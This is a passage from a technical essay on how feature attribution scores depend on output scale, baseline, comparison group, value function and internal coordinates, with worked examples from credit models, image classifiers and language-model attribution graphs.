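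Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much the choice of output scale matters in a real language model. He applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions, and ranked the tokens of each prompt by their scores. He compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking for the logit correlated at 0.57 with the ranking for the log-probability and at 0.62 with the ranking for the probability. The log-probability and the probability agreed least, at 0.47. Neither of these two quantities depends on the softmax shift, so their disagreement must come from the nonlinear relation between them or from errors in the calculation. Such errors are plausible because OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection changes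 as the inputs change along the path from the baseline. Nguyen found that the scores then often fail to add up to the change in output they should account for.

### Averaging before or after the conversion

In the examples so far, $v(S)$ was the output for a single input. Many value functions instead average the output over several reference cases, and the result can then depend on whether the conversion to another scale comes before or after averaging. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely cases, whose log-odds of 0 and 4 average 2. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, and this corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

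The way a bank averages its reference applicants can change the sign of a score, even if the score is labelled "log-odds" either way. Suppose an applicant has log-odds of 1.5 and differs only in income from two reference applicants, who have log-odds of 0 and 4. If the bank averages the reference applicants' log-odds, it gets 2, and her income scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If it averages their probabilities and then converts the result to log-odds, it gets 1.05, and her income scores 1.5 − 1.05 = +0.45.

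This effect also explains some results that seem to contradict the rule for two features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) simulates a million cases for a model whose log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features. With a single baseline, changing the scale of such a model's output could not change the sign of either feature's score or the order of the two features. But the paper's value function averages over the unknown feature separately on each scale.

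| Average log-odds | Spread of the two features | Cases where the sign differs | Cases where the top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

The spread is the standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the log-odds, and the last two columns compare log-odds with probabilities. When the spread is tiny, all cases lie on an almost straight stretch of the logistic curve, and the two scales agree. When it is larger, learning a feature's value changes the average probability both by moving the expected log-odds and by reducing the uncertainty around them. A feature exactly at its average has only the second effect, so it scores zero in log-odds. If the average log-odds are above zero, it still scores more than zero in probability, because a drop in the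 log-odds would have lowered the probability more than an equal rise would have raised it.

The percentages come from normally distributed data and may not hold for a real portfolio. The mechanism doesn't depend on that assumption, though, and the ranking of features can change in practice too. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show a tree model whose most important features rank differently in log-odds and in probabilities. They computed the probability scores by rescaling the log-odds scores. For each reference case, this method multiplies all the log-odds scores by the same number, the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. The ratios between features' scores therefore stay the same for each reference case, and the new order comes from combining many cases. Shapley values computed directly on the probability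 can differ from these rescaled scores even with a single reference case. For the bank's applicant, rescaling keeps the score for debt at 1.5 times the score for income, while the direct calculation gives 1.56.

### Reasons for choosing a scale

Many researchers choose log-odds or logits because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes two redundant cues that both support a prediction. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements by language models, 59% of the examples had a probability of "acceptable" below 0.1, so shifts in probability were negligible and the log-ratio was easier to work with. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits partly because gradients through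 the softmax vanish for confident predictions, but acknowledges that the method then misses parts of the network that suppress an answer.

Log-odds have the opposite fault when probabilities are near 0 or 1, because they magnify differences that hardly matter. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports differences in probability as well as in logits, because differences in probability always lie between −1 and 1 and are easier to compare across prompts.

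Delaunay tested both scales on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. One model judged, with 98.7% confidence, that a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech needed immediate care. The word "droop" ranked fifth by Shapley value for the probability and first for the log-odds. Over 100 inputs, however, log-odds were not consistently better. When Delaunay removed the top words in each ranking and measured the effect, each version did slightly better on its own scale, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

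The scales did differ when Delaunay planted rules in the instructions and used interactions between pairs of words to recover them. When either of two code words was enough to trigger an answer, interactions measured in log-odds recovered the rule in 98% of cases, compared with 88% for probabilities. When the rule required both words, log-odds recovered it in 91% of cases and probabilities in 100%. We would expect this from the shape of the curve. If either word is enough, having both pushes the probability close to 1, where log-odds spread out differences that are compressed on the probability scale. If both are needed, one word alone leaves the probability close to 0, where log-odds magnify noise.

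Image benchmarks don't favour one scale either. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a hidden trigger, so they knew which pixels were responsible. Methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits. The test measures whether a heatmap highlights the trigger. A heatmap of a single logit can do that well, but its scores could still change in size or sign under a softmax shift.

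A better argument for log-odds is that evidence adds up on that scale. Sudjianto and Burakov use an example in which a borrower's card balances raise the estimated probability of default from 10% to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. By Bayes' rule, evidence of the same strength adds 0.81 to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. In percentage points, it adds 10 when the starting probability is 10%, 19 at 50%, and 5 at 90%. A score in log-odds can therefore measure the strength of a piece of information separately from what was known before.

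Sudjianto and Burakov describe the limits of this argument. The contributions of separate features can be added only if the features don't overlap or interact as evidence. For example, two copies of the same missed-payment record each add nothing once the other is known, even though the missed payment is informative. The argument concerns evidence about who defaults, so it applies to a model's scores only if the model's probabilities are accurate. It also requires the value function to average probabilities before converting them to log-odds, whereas the value function for Shapley values of a log-odds output averages the log-odds.

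Additive conjoint measurement favours log-odds for the bank's model because the model is additive on that scale, whatever the facts about defaults. If no rescaling can make a model additive, this reason doesn't apply, and the choice of scale has to depend on what the user wants to know.

Kumar and Chandran recommend this last approach, explaining the output that the user acts on. A bank that forecasts defaults across thousands of loans has good reason to use probabilities, because the expected number of defaults is the sum of the individual probabilities. A developer who wants to know which features make predictions worse can explain the model's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Chen and colleagues did this for a mortality model after changing the unit of body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The scores for the model's output followed much the same pattern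 in the affected records as in the others. Weight stood out as a source of error in the scores for the loss, but only among people who had died.

For a bank that only accepts or rejects, Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. That explanation answers the applicant's question most directly, but the scores depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the bank approves everyone with log-odds of at least 0. The three features can be changed from the typical successful applicant's values to this applicant's in six orders. Debt turns approval into refusal in four of them, and income and credit history do so in one each. Debt therefore scores −0.67 and the other two score −0.17 each, so debt now counts four times as much as income. If the bank lowers the cut-off to −0.3, the applicant is still refused, but debt and income score −0.5 each and credit history scores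 0.

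## The baseline and the treatment of absent features

The bank compared its declined applicant with a typical successful one. Suppose it now compares her with its average applicant, who earns $50,000, owes $25,000 and has four years of credit history.

| Feature | Score against the typical successful applicant | Score against the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Income | −0.8 | −0.4 |
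| Credit history | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Sum | −2.5 | −0.9 |

Debt has the largest score in one column and income in the other. A change in the output's unit can't do this, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. To get from one baseline $r$ to another baseline $r'$, we need to know the model and both comparison applicants. For a linear model with weights $w_i$,

$$\phi_i(r') = \phi_i(r) + w_i\,(r_i - r'_i)$$

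so each feature's score shifts by its own amount.

A statement about an attribution score is incomplete and cannot be checked until it names the baseline, just as "Ada is taller" cannot be checked until it names a second person. The full statement is "debt lowered the log-odds by 1.2 compared with $r$", and its truth value stays the same when the units change, provided the baseline is converted too. A different baseline can change even the sign of the score, since debt scores +1.2 against somebody who owes 50 thousand. Both statements are still meaningful, as are the statements that Ada is taller than Boris and shorter than Carla. If we treated the baseline as a convention like the unit, a meaningful statement would have to stay true for every baseline, and hardly any would.

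Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, reach a similar view from psychology. People usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on who is asking. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, rather than with all the essays. Merrick and Taly therefore argue that whoever needs the explanation should choose the references deliberately. They tried this on a loan-default model that had given a high-income borrower a score of 0.28 and rejected her. Compared with all applications, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared only with accepted applications, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set would conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the rejection.

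The baseline can also leave out features the applicant can't act on. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and the whole gap is attributed to things she could change. The zero is correct for that comparison, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't use age.

### Baselines that nobody chose

People often use the software's default baseline without having a particular question in mind. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article about image classifiers, a baseline of all zeros seems to be common practice. The article gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it is a strange way to represent missing information. If a patient did have a reading of zero, Integrated Gradients would give blood sugar a score of zero, because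 the patient and the baseline don't differ on it.

A score computed against a default baseline is still meaningful. The zero correctly measures how much blood sugar separates this patient from someone else with no blood sugar. But no doctor would ask for that comparison, so the statement is true but useless. It becomes harmful when the doctor reads "blood sugar contributed nothing" and assumes a comparison with a healthy patient. Looking up the default and including it in the statement prevents that misreading, though it doesn't make the comparison useful.

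The objection is stronger for images, where it may be unclear what a sensible comparison would be. The article explains the predictions of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can't highlight black pixels, even if they belong to the animal in the picture, such as a killer whale. Any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. The article considers four alternatives:

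- The valid image furthest from the original. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information.
- A blurred copy. This favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when the image is blurred.
- Uniform random noise. Some pixels will match the original by chance and get almost no score.
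- The original with random noise added, which has the same problem.

Averaging over many random baselines evens out chance matches between baseline and input. But someone has to choose the noise distribution, and the article raises the possibility that this only postpones the problem.

These baselines are all meant to represent "no information", but a picture always contains some. The whale's black skin contributed nothing compared with a black image, but the network may still have used it.

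When several baselines are defensible and we have no question that calls for a particular one, we can still make statements that hold for all of them. Debt counted against the bank's applicant whether we compare her with the typical successful applicant or the average applicant. But debt counted for more than income only when we compare her with the typical successful applicant.

### Comparing with a group

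Many analysts use a group of reference cases instead of a single one. The value function then averages the output over the group:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ is the actual values of the features in $S$, and $R_{\bar S}$ is the values of all other features in a randomly drawn reference case $R$. Researchers call this value function interventional because it sets the features in $S$ to their actual values regardless of which values usually occur together.

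Merrick and Taly prove that a Shapley value computed against a group of reference cases is the average of the Shapley values computed against each case separately. A statement about the score should therefore say that it describes an average comparison with that group. The average can hide large individual scores. In one of their examples, a model predicts 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The time of day scores only 3 rentals on average, compared with 47 for temperature, yet it has the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its scores are strongly positive against some hours and strongly negative against others, so they nearly cancel in the average.

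The average also needs enough reference cases. With 100 cases, the score for time of day was −10 (95% confidence interval −36 to 15). With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1.

Analysts can draw reference cases from the same data in different ways. Take two yes-or-no features that always match, so that half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and a model that multiplies them. If we draw whole cases, the average output is 0.5. If we draw each feature separately, we also get (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the average falls to 0.25. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to show that the two procedures differ. For the input (1, 1), the scores have to add up to 0.5 when we draw whole cases and 0.75 when we draw features separately.

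The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They explained the log-odds of default, so a positive score counts against the applicant. One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the limit on her credit cards and other revolving credit.

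| | 50 random applicants who just passed | 50 similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of revolving credit | 53% | 27% |
| Score for overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Score for revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Overdue accounts are the leading reason when she is compared with the random group. Its members use as much of their credit as she does, so revolving credit hardly separates her from them. Everyone in the similar group has also been overdue, but they use about half as much of their credit, so revolving credit becomes the leading reason. The totals are almost identical, so a completeness check would not reveal that the comparison group had changed.

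Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because her scores moved the most, so she isn't typical. But changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants in their simulations. When they kept the group and replaced the fitted model with the true formula for default risk, the leading reason changed for only 7%. The choice of group therefore mattered more than the model's errors in this simulation. Sudjianto and Burakov regard that choice as a policy decision that the attribution method can't settle, and American lending rules accept more than one comparison group.

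### Conditional scores

SHAP's original value function instead averages only over cases that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Conditional scores describe what we learn about the output from finding out a feature's value, while interventional scores describe how the output changes when we replace that value. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

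Sundararajan and Najmi show how much conditional and interventional Shapley scores can differ. Their model is $f(x, y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. Almost all the data are split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), and there is one very rare point, (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5 and the output at (5, 5) is 25, so the gap to explain is 22.5. If we first learn that $x = 5$, the point must be (5, 5), so the expected output rises to 25 and learning $y$ adds nothing. If we learn $y$ first, $y$ is credited with the whole gap. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a conditional score of 11.25, while the interventional scores are 0 for $x$ and 22.5 for $y$.

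This could badly mislead an auditor who is checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. The opposite mistake is also possible. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, as if the model used both equally. The interventional scores are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

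Conditional scores also depend heavily on how we estimate the averages. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, learning any one feature identifies the person, and all features get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten had identical scores.

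The interventional treatment has its own weakness, because it runs the model on cases that can't exist. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) give the example of combining one person's "never married" with another person's "husband" in census data. They trained a network to predict income from these data. The interventional scores, averaged over many people, showed the model relying more on marital status than on family relationship. The conditional scores for the two were equal, because each feature nearly determines the other.

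This matters for the argument about redescription. Take the formula

$$g(x, y) = y^2 + (x - 1)(y - 5)$$

The second formula gives the same outputs as $y^2$ at all three points in Sundararajan and Najmi's data. If no other points are possible, the two formulas describe the same model. Yet the interventional score of $x$ is 0 under the first formula and −7 under the second, while its conditional score is 11.25 under both. In that case, "the model ignores $x$" describes only the formula, not the model's behaviour on valid inputs. If a point like (5, 1) can occur, the formulas are two different models, and the objection to conditional scores stands. So before rejecting conditional scores for crediting an ignored feature, we need to know which combinations of values can occur.

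Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional scores, which are true to the model, and conditional scores, which are true to the data, are both legitimate. Their example is a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received a conditional score because it is correlated with the features that were, and the scores of those features fell. Conditional scores could therefore help reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature, although, they note, a plain analysis of correlations could do that too.

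They then compared the two treatments on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to the average one at a time. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The second task, which is more informative, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the conditional scores, which spread credit over the group, recovered more of the 40. But switching to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the interventional scores.

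Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are best for most explanations of models. I think they are right about statements such as "the bank's model used her debt", as long as the mixed cases are plausible applicants. A conditional score instead supports the statement "knowing her debt lowers the output we should expect from the model among people like those in the data", which is incomplete until we name the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two a source of controversy.

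### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how often attribution methods disagree in practice. They used four datasets: COMPAS records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applications, a large collection of news sentences, and photographs. They tested four kinds of model on the two tabular datasets, one on the text, and one on the photographs. For these models, they compared LIME, a version of SHAP with interventional averages, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They measured agreement in six ways, based on the top features and their signs and order.

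The attribution methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over regions, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

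In one set of interviews, 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction. In a separate study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and chose between them when the explanations disagreed. They often gave reasons that had little to do with the case at hand, such as the theory behind a method or how recently it was published. Only a few attributed the disagreement to a difference in what the methods measure. One said the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with "some baseline individual state" or the model's immediate local behaviour.

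That participant had a good explanation for much of the pattern. On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how a small change in a feature would affect the output, while the other two methods measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

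This is easy to check in logistic regression, one of the models in the study, because its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. The exact scores are $w_i$ for the gradient, $w_i x_i$ for gradient times input, and $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ for Integrated Gradients. The two pairs disagreed here too, so the disagreement can't be due to methods failing to approximate a complicated model.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that in complex models, methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations". Perhaps some do, since the methods disagreed about as much, or more, on the neural network as on logistic regression. But the experiment can't separate errors from differences in what the methods measure, because they weren't all set up to measure the same thing. To find out how much disagreement remains when they are, someone would have to rerun them with the same baseline, output scale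 and list of features.

Some would certainly be left. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line between them, the second number is always the smaller one, so only its slope counts, and Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. For the baseline Shapley value, switching on either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and adding the other raises it to 1. Each feature therefore scores 0.5. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which does not follow from its own definition.)

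Both methods explain the same output against the same baseline, so naming the baseline isn't enough to decide whether the first feature contributed anything. Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limited the output as both features rose together. Its scores depend on how the features are coded. If we record the first feature as its cube root, it scores about 0.45 instead of 0. The baseline Shapley value measures what each feature adds when it switches in one step. The Integrated Gradients score of 0 doesn't mean that the first feature could have stayed at its baseline, because the output would then have been 0 instead of 1. When features interact, a complete statement must name the method as well as the baseline.

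## Scores for neurons and other internal parts

Attribution methods can also score the parts inside a network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction that researchers have picked out. A neuron's value has no unit that means something outside the model, unlike an applicant's income in a bank's model, which is in dollars. Only the weights before and after the neuron set its scale, and we can often change both without changing what the network does.

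### Rescaling a hidden unit

A ReLU unit (rectified linear unit) adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles the unit's value, or activation, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for any $\alpha > 0$:

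$$w \to \alpha w, \qquad b \to \alpha b, \qquad v \to v/\alpha$$

Here $w$ is the incoming weights, $b$ the bias and $v$ the outgoing weights. Every unit can have its own $\alpha$.

Suppose two ReLU units have activations of 3 and 4 and outgoing weights of 3 and 2, so the output is 9 + 8 = 17. We double the first unit's activation and halve its outgoing weight.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 1 after doubling | Unit 2 |
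|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The output is still 17, but the rankings by activation and by gradient have both reversed. Only the ranking by gradient times activation is unchanged. According to *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), many papers use either the activation or this product as a stand-in for a unit's importance, but only the product passes the invariance test. The paper's own score, conductance, also passes. It is calculated along the same straight line as Integrated Gradients, by multiplying the output's gradient with respect to the unit by the unit's change at each step and adding up the results, so $\alpha$ cancels.

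In Stevens's terms, a ReLU neuron's activation has a ratio scale. Its unit of measurement is arbitrary, but its zero is fixed, because the neuron outputs exactly zero whenever it is off, whatever $\alpha$ is. Gradient times activation therefore has a natural baseline, the neuron being off. Gradient times input had no such baseline for temperature. The neuron's index is just a label. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) lists reordering neurons, alongside rescaling them, as a change that leaves a ReLU network's function intact.

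Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply a nonlinear function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If we multiply the second sum and the outgoing weights by −1, the activation and the gradient both change sign, but their product does not.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how rescaling affects a common rule for shrinking networks, which removes the units whose activations vary least. He rescaled the units of a ReLU network by factors between 0.01 and 100, without changing the network's function. The units that the rule kept before and after rescaling had an overlap of 0.35 (shared units divided by all units in either selection), about the same as two random selections would have. Multiplying each unit's variance by its squared outgoing weights cancels the factors, and the two selections were then identical. A bad ranking may make little practical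 difference if the network is retrained afterwards. When Asiaee pruned part of a small image classifier and retrained it, every method, including random removal, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. But a bad ranking still doesn't support a claim about which units mattered in the original network, even if retraining restores accuracy.

### Rotating the coordinates

Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each token separately. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that layers read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so we can rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust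 the matrices to match without changing the function the model computes.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates, with values (3, 1) and gradients (2, −1). Gradient times activation gives 6 to the first coordinate and −1 to the second, 5 in total. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (2.83, −1.41) and the gradients (0.71, −2.12), so the scores are 2 and 3. The second coordinate now matters most, and its score has changed sign. If we instead turn the axes until the first one points along (3, 1), the first coordinate scores 5 and the second scores 0. Turning the axes changes the scores but not the model's behaviour, so "coordinate 12 matters most" is not a statement about that behaviour, even when the score is gradient times activation, which rescaling doesn't change.

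The total of 5 is the same in all three versions. If (3, 1) is what one attention head added to the stream, we can say that this head contributed 5, whichever coordinates we use. A score for a stated direction also stays the same, as long as we convert the direction to the new coordinates.

Researchers call a basis, or set of coordinate axes, privileged if something singles it out. A ReLU singles out a basis because it treats each coordinate separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (0, −1.41) and the ReLU returns (0, 0), which no later matrix can turn into (1, 0). *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes where a transformer's weights can absorb a rotation.

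| Place in the network | Changes that leave the function the same | Can a single coordinate's score be meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, with suitable normalization | No |
| Values inside an attention head | Any rotation, shared by heads that share values | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary position coding | Rotations within fixed pairs of coordinates | Only for the pair |
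| Hidden ReLU units of an MLP | Reordering and positive rescaling | Yes, if rescaling cancels |

(Queries and keys are the numbers that determine which tokens a head attends to.)

The first row depends on how the model normalizes the stream. *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root-mean-square size, gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a rotation. Standard LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists it among the parts that restrict changes of basis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds another restriction, the separate multiplier that many models apply to each coordinate after normalization. If a weight matrix comes directly after these multipliers, we can fold them into the matrix before rotating.

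Training can also make some coordinates look special even when the architecture treats them all alike. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values. Random axes would have spread those extremes out. The extremes remained in a version whose normalization is unaffected by rotation, yet randomly rotating that trained model barely changed its loss. The researchers suspect that Adam, the training algorithm, is the cause because it adjusts its steps separately for each weight, but they didn't prove this.

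A coordinate can have unusual statistics without having any special role in the function the model computes, although its extreme values still matter to an engineer compressing the stored numbers.

### Features from a learned dictionary

Researchers often learn a set of directions instead of using the network's own coordinates. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry, which researchers call a feature, has an activation that sets how much of its direction to add. If we rotate the stream, the dictionary can rotate with it, so the features' scores depend on the dictionary and not on the axes.

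A feature's scale is arbitrary, because an activation of 4 with a direction of length 1 adds the same vector as an activation of 2 with a direction of length 2. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank features by activation multiplied by length, which is 4 in both cases. Claiming that one feature fired twice as strongly as another requires a convention like this for comparing their scales.

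The features themselves also vary with the dictionary's random starting weights and its size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and that features of larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic parts.

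In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specialized as the dictionary grew. In another prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital", and the researchers grouped them by hand because only the initial D mattered. If those three features scored 2 each and another feature scored 3, the other feature would rank first until the three were grouped, when their combined score of 6 would move it to second.

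Dictionary features can be useful even though some of them change between training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. The unstable features also reflect groups of directions that recur, but each run divides these groups into features differently. A statement about such a group can therefore be safer than one about a single feature. Changing the dictionary does more than redescribe the same information, however, because two dictionaries usually leave out different parts of the activation.

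### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used learned features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. They replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read from the stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they kept the attention patterns and the normalization factors fixed and added whatever the dictionary had missed as error terms. The result gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

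$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of the target's input with respect to it, and $h_t$ is the target's input before its activation threshold. The sum includes the prompt's tokens and the error terms as sources.

An edge weight is gradient times activation, where the output being explained is the target's input. The baseline is the source being off, with attention and normalization unchanged. Rescaling the source leaves the edge weight the same, but doubling the scale of the target doubles the weight of every edge into it, so raw weights can be compared as a ratio only between edges into the same target.

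To compare influence across the whole graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. This removes the target's scale, but also the edges' signs. If edges of +6 and −5 enter a target, its net input is only 1, but their shares are 55% and 45%. Each share measures one source's portion of the total influence on the target, including influences that cancel, not how much of the target's activation that source explains.

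Two scores measure how much of this influence comes from features and tokens instead of unexplained error. The completeness score is the average explained share of the influence entering each node, with more weight given to nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence, traced along whole paths, that begins at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error term. If each step of a five-step path loses 10% to error, only 59% of the influence remains, so the replacement score is usually much lower. Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on 100 prompts, using four rules for deciding which features are active.

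| Rule for active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Thresholds estimated after training | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Fixed total, divided freely among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even with the best rule, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error terms. The first row has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to the row's larger number of active features. Reports of a replacement score should therefore include the number of active features. Published graphs usually leave out more, because researchers prune them to make them readable. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the default pruning left 55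 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, compared with 236 nodes and 0.87 under a milder setting.

These percentages don't count everything that is missing. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph connected the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after the label "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. The error terms don't include this gap, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still miss the main step.

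The error terms are also specific to a single prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the adjusted model matches the original only on that input. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with the dictionary in place but without error terms, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. They also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which supports using the graphs to find promising mechanisms but not treating each edge as an exact measurement.

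A different dictionary can even change how many steps a calculation appears to have. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoders could rewrite the network's multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps with the same outputs. An edge that skips a step then correctly describes the replacement but not the original network.

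### Output measures in activation patching

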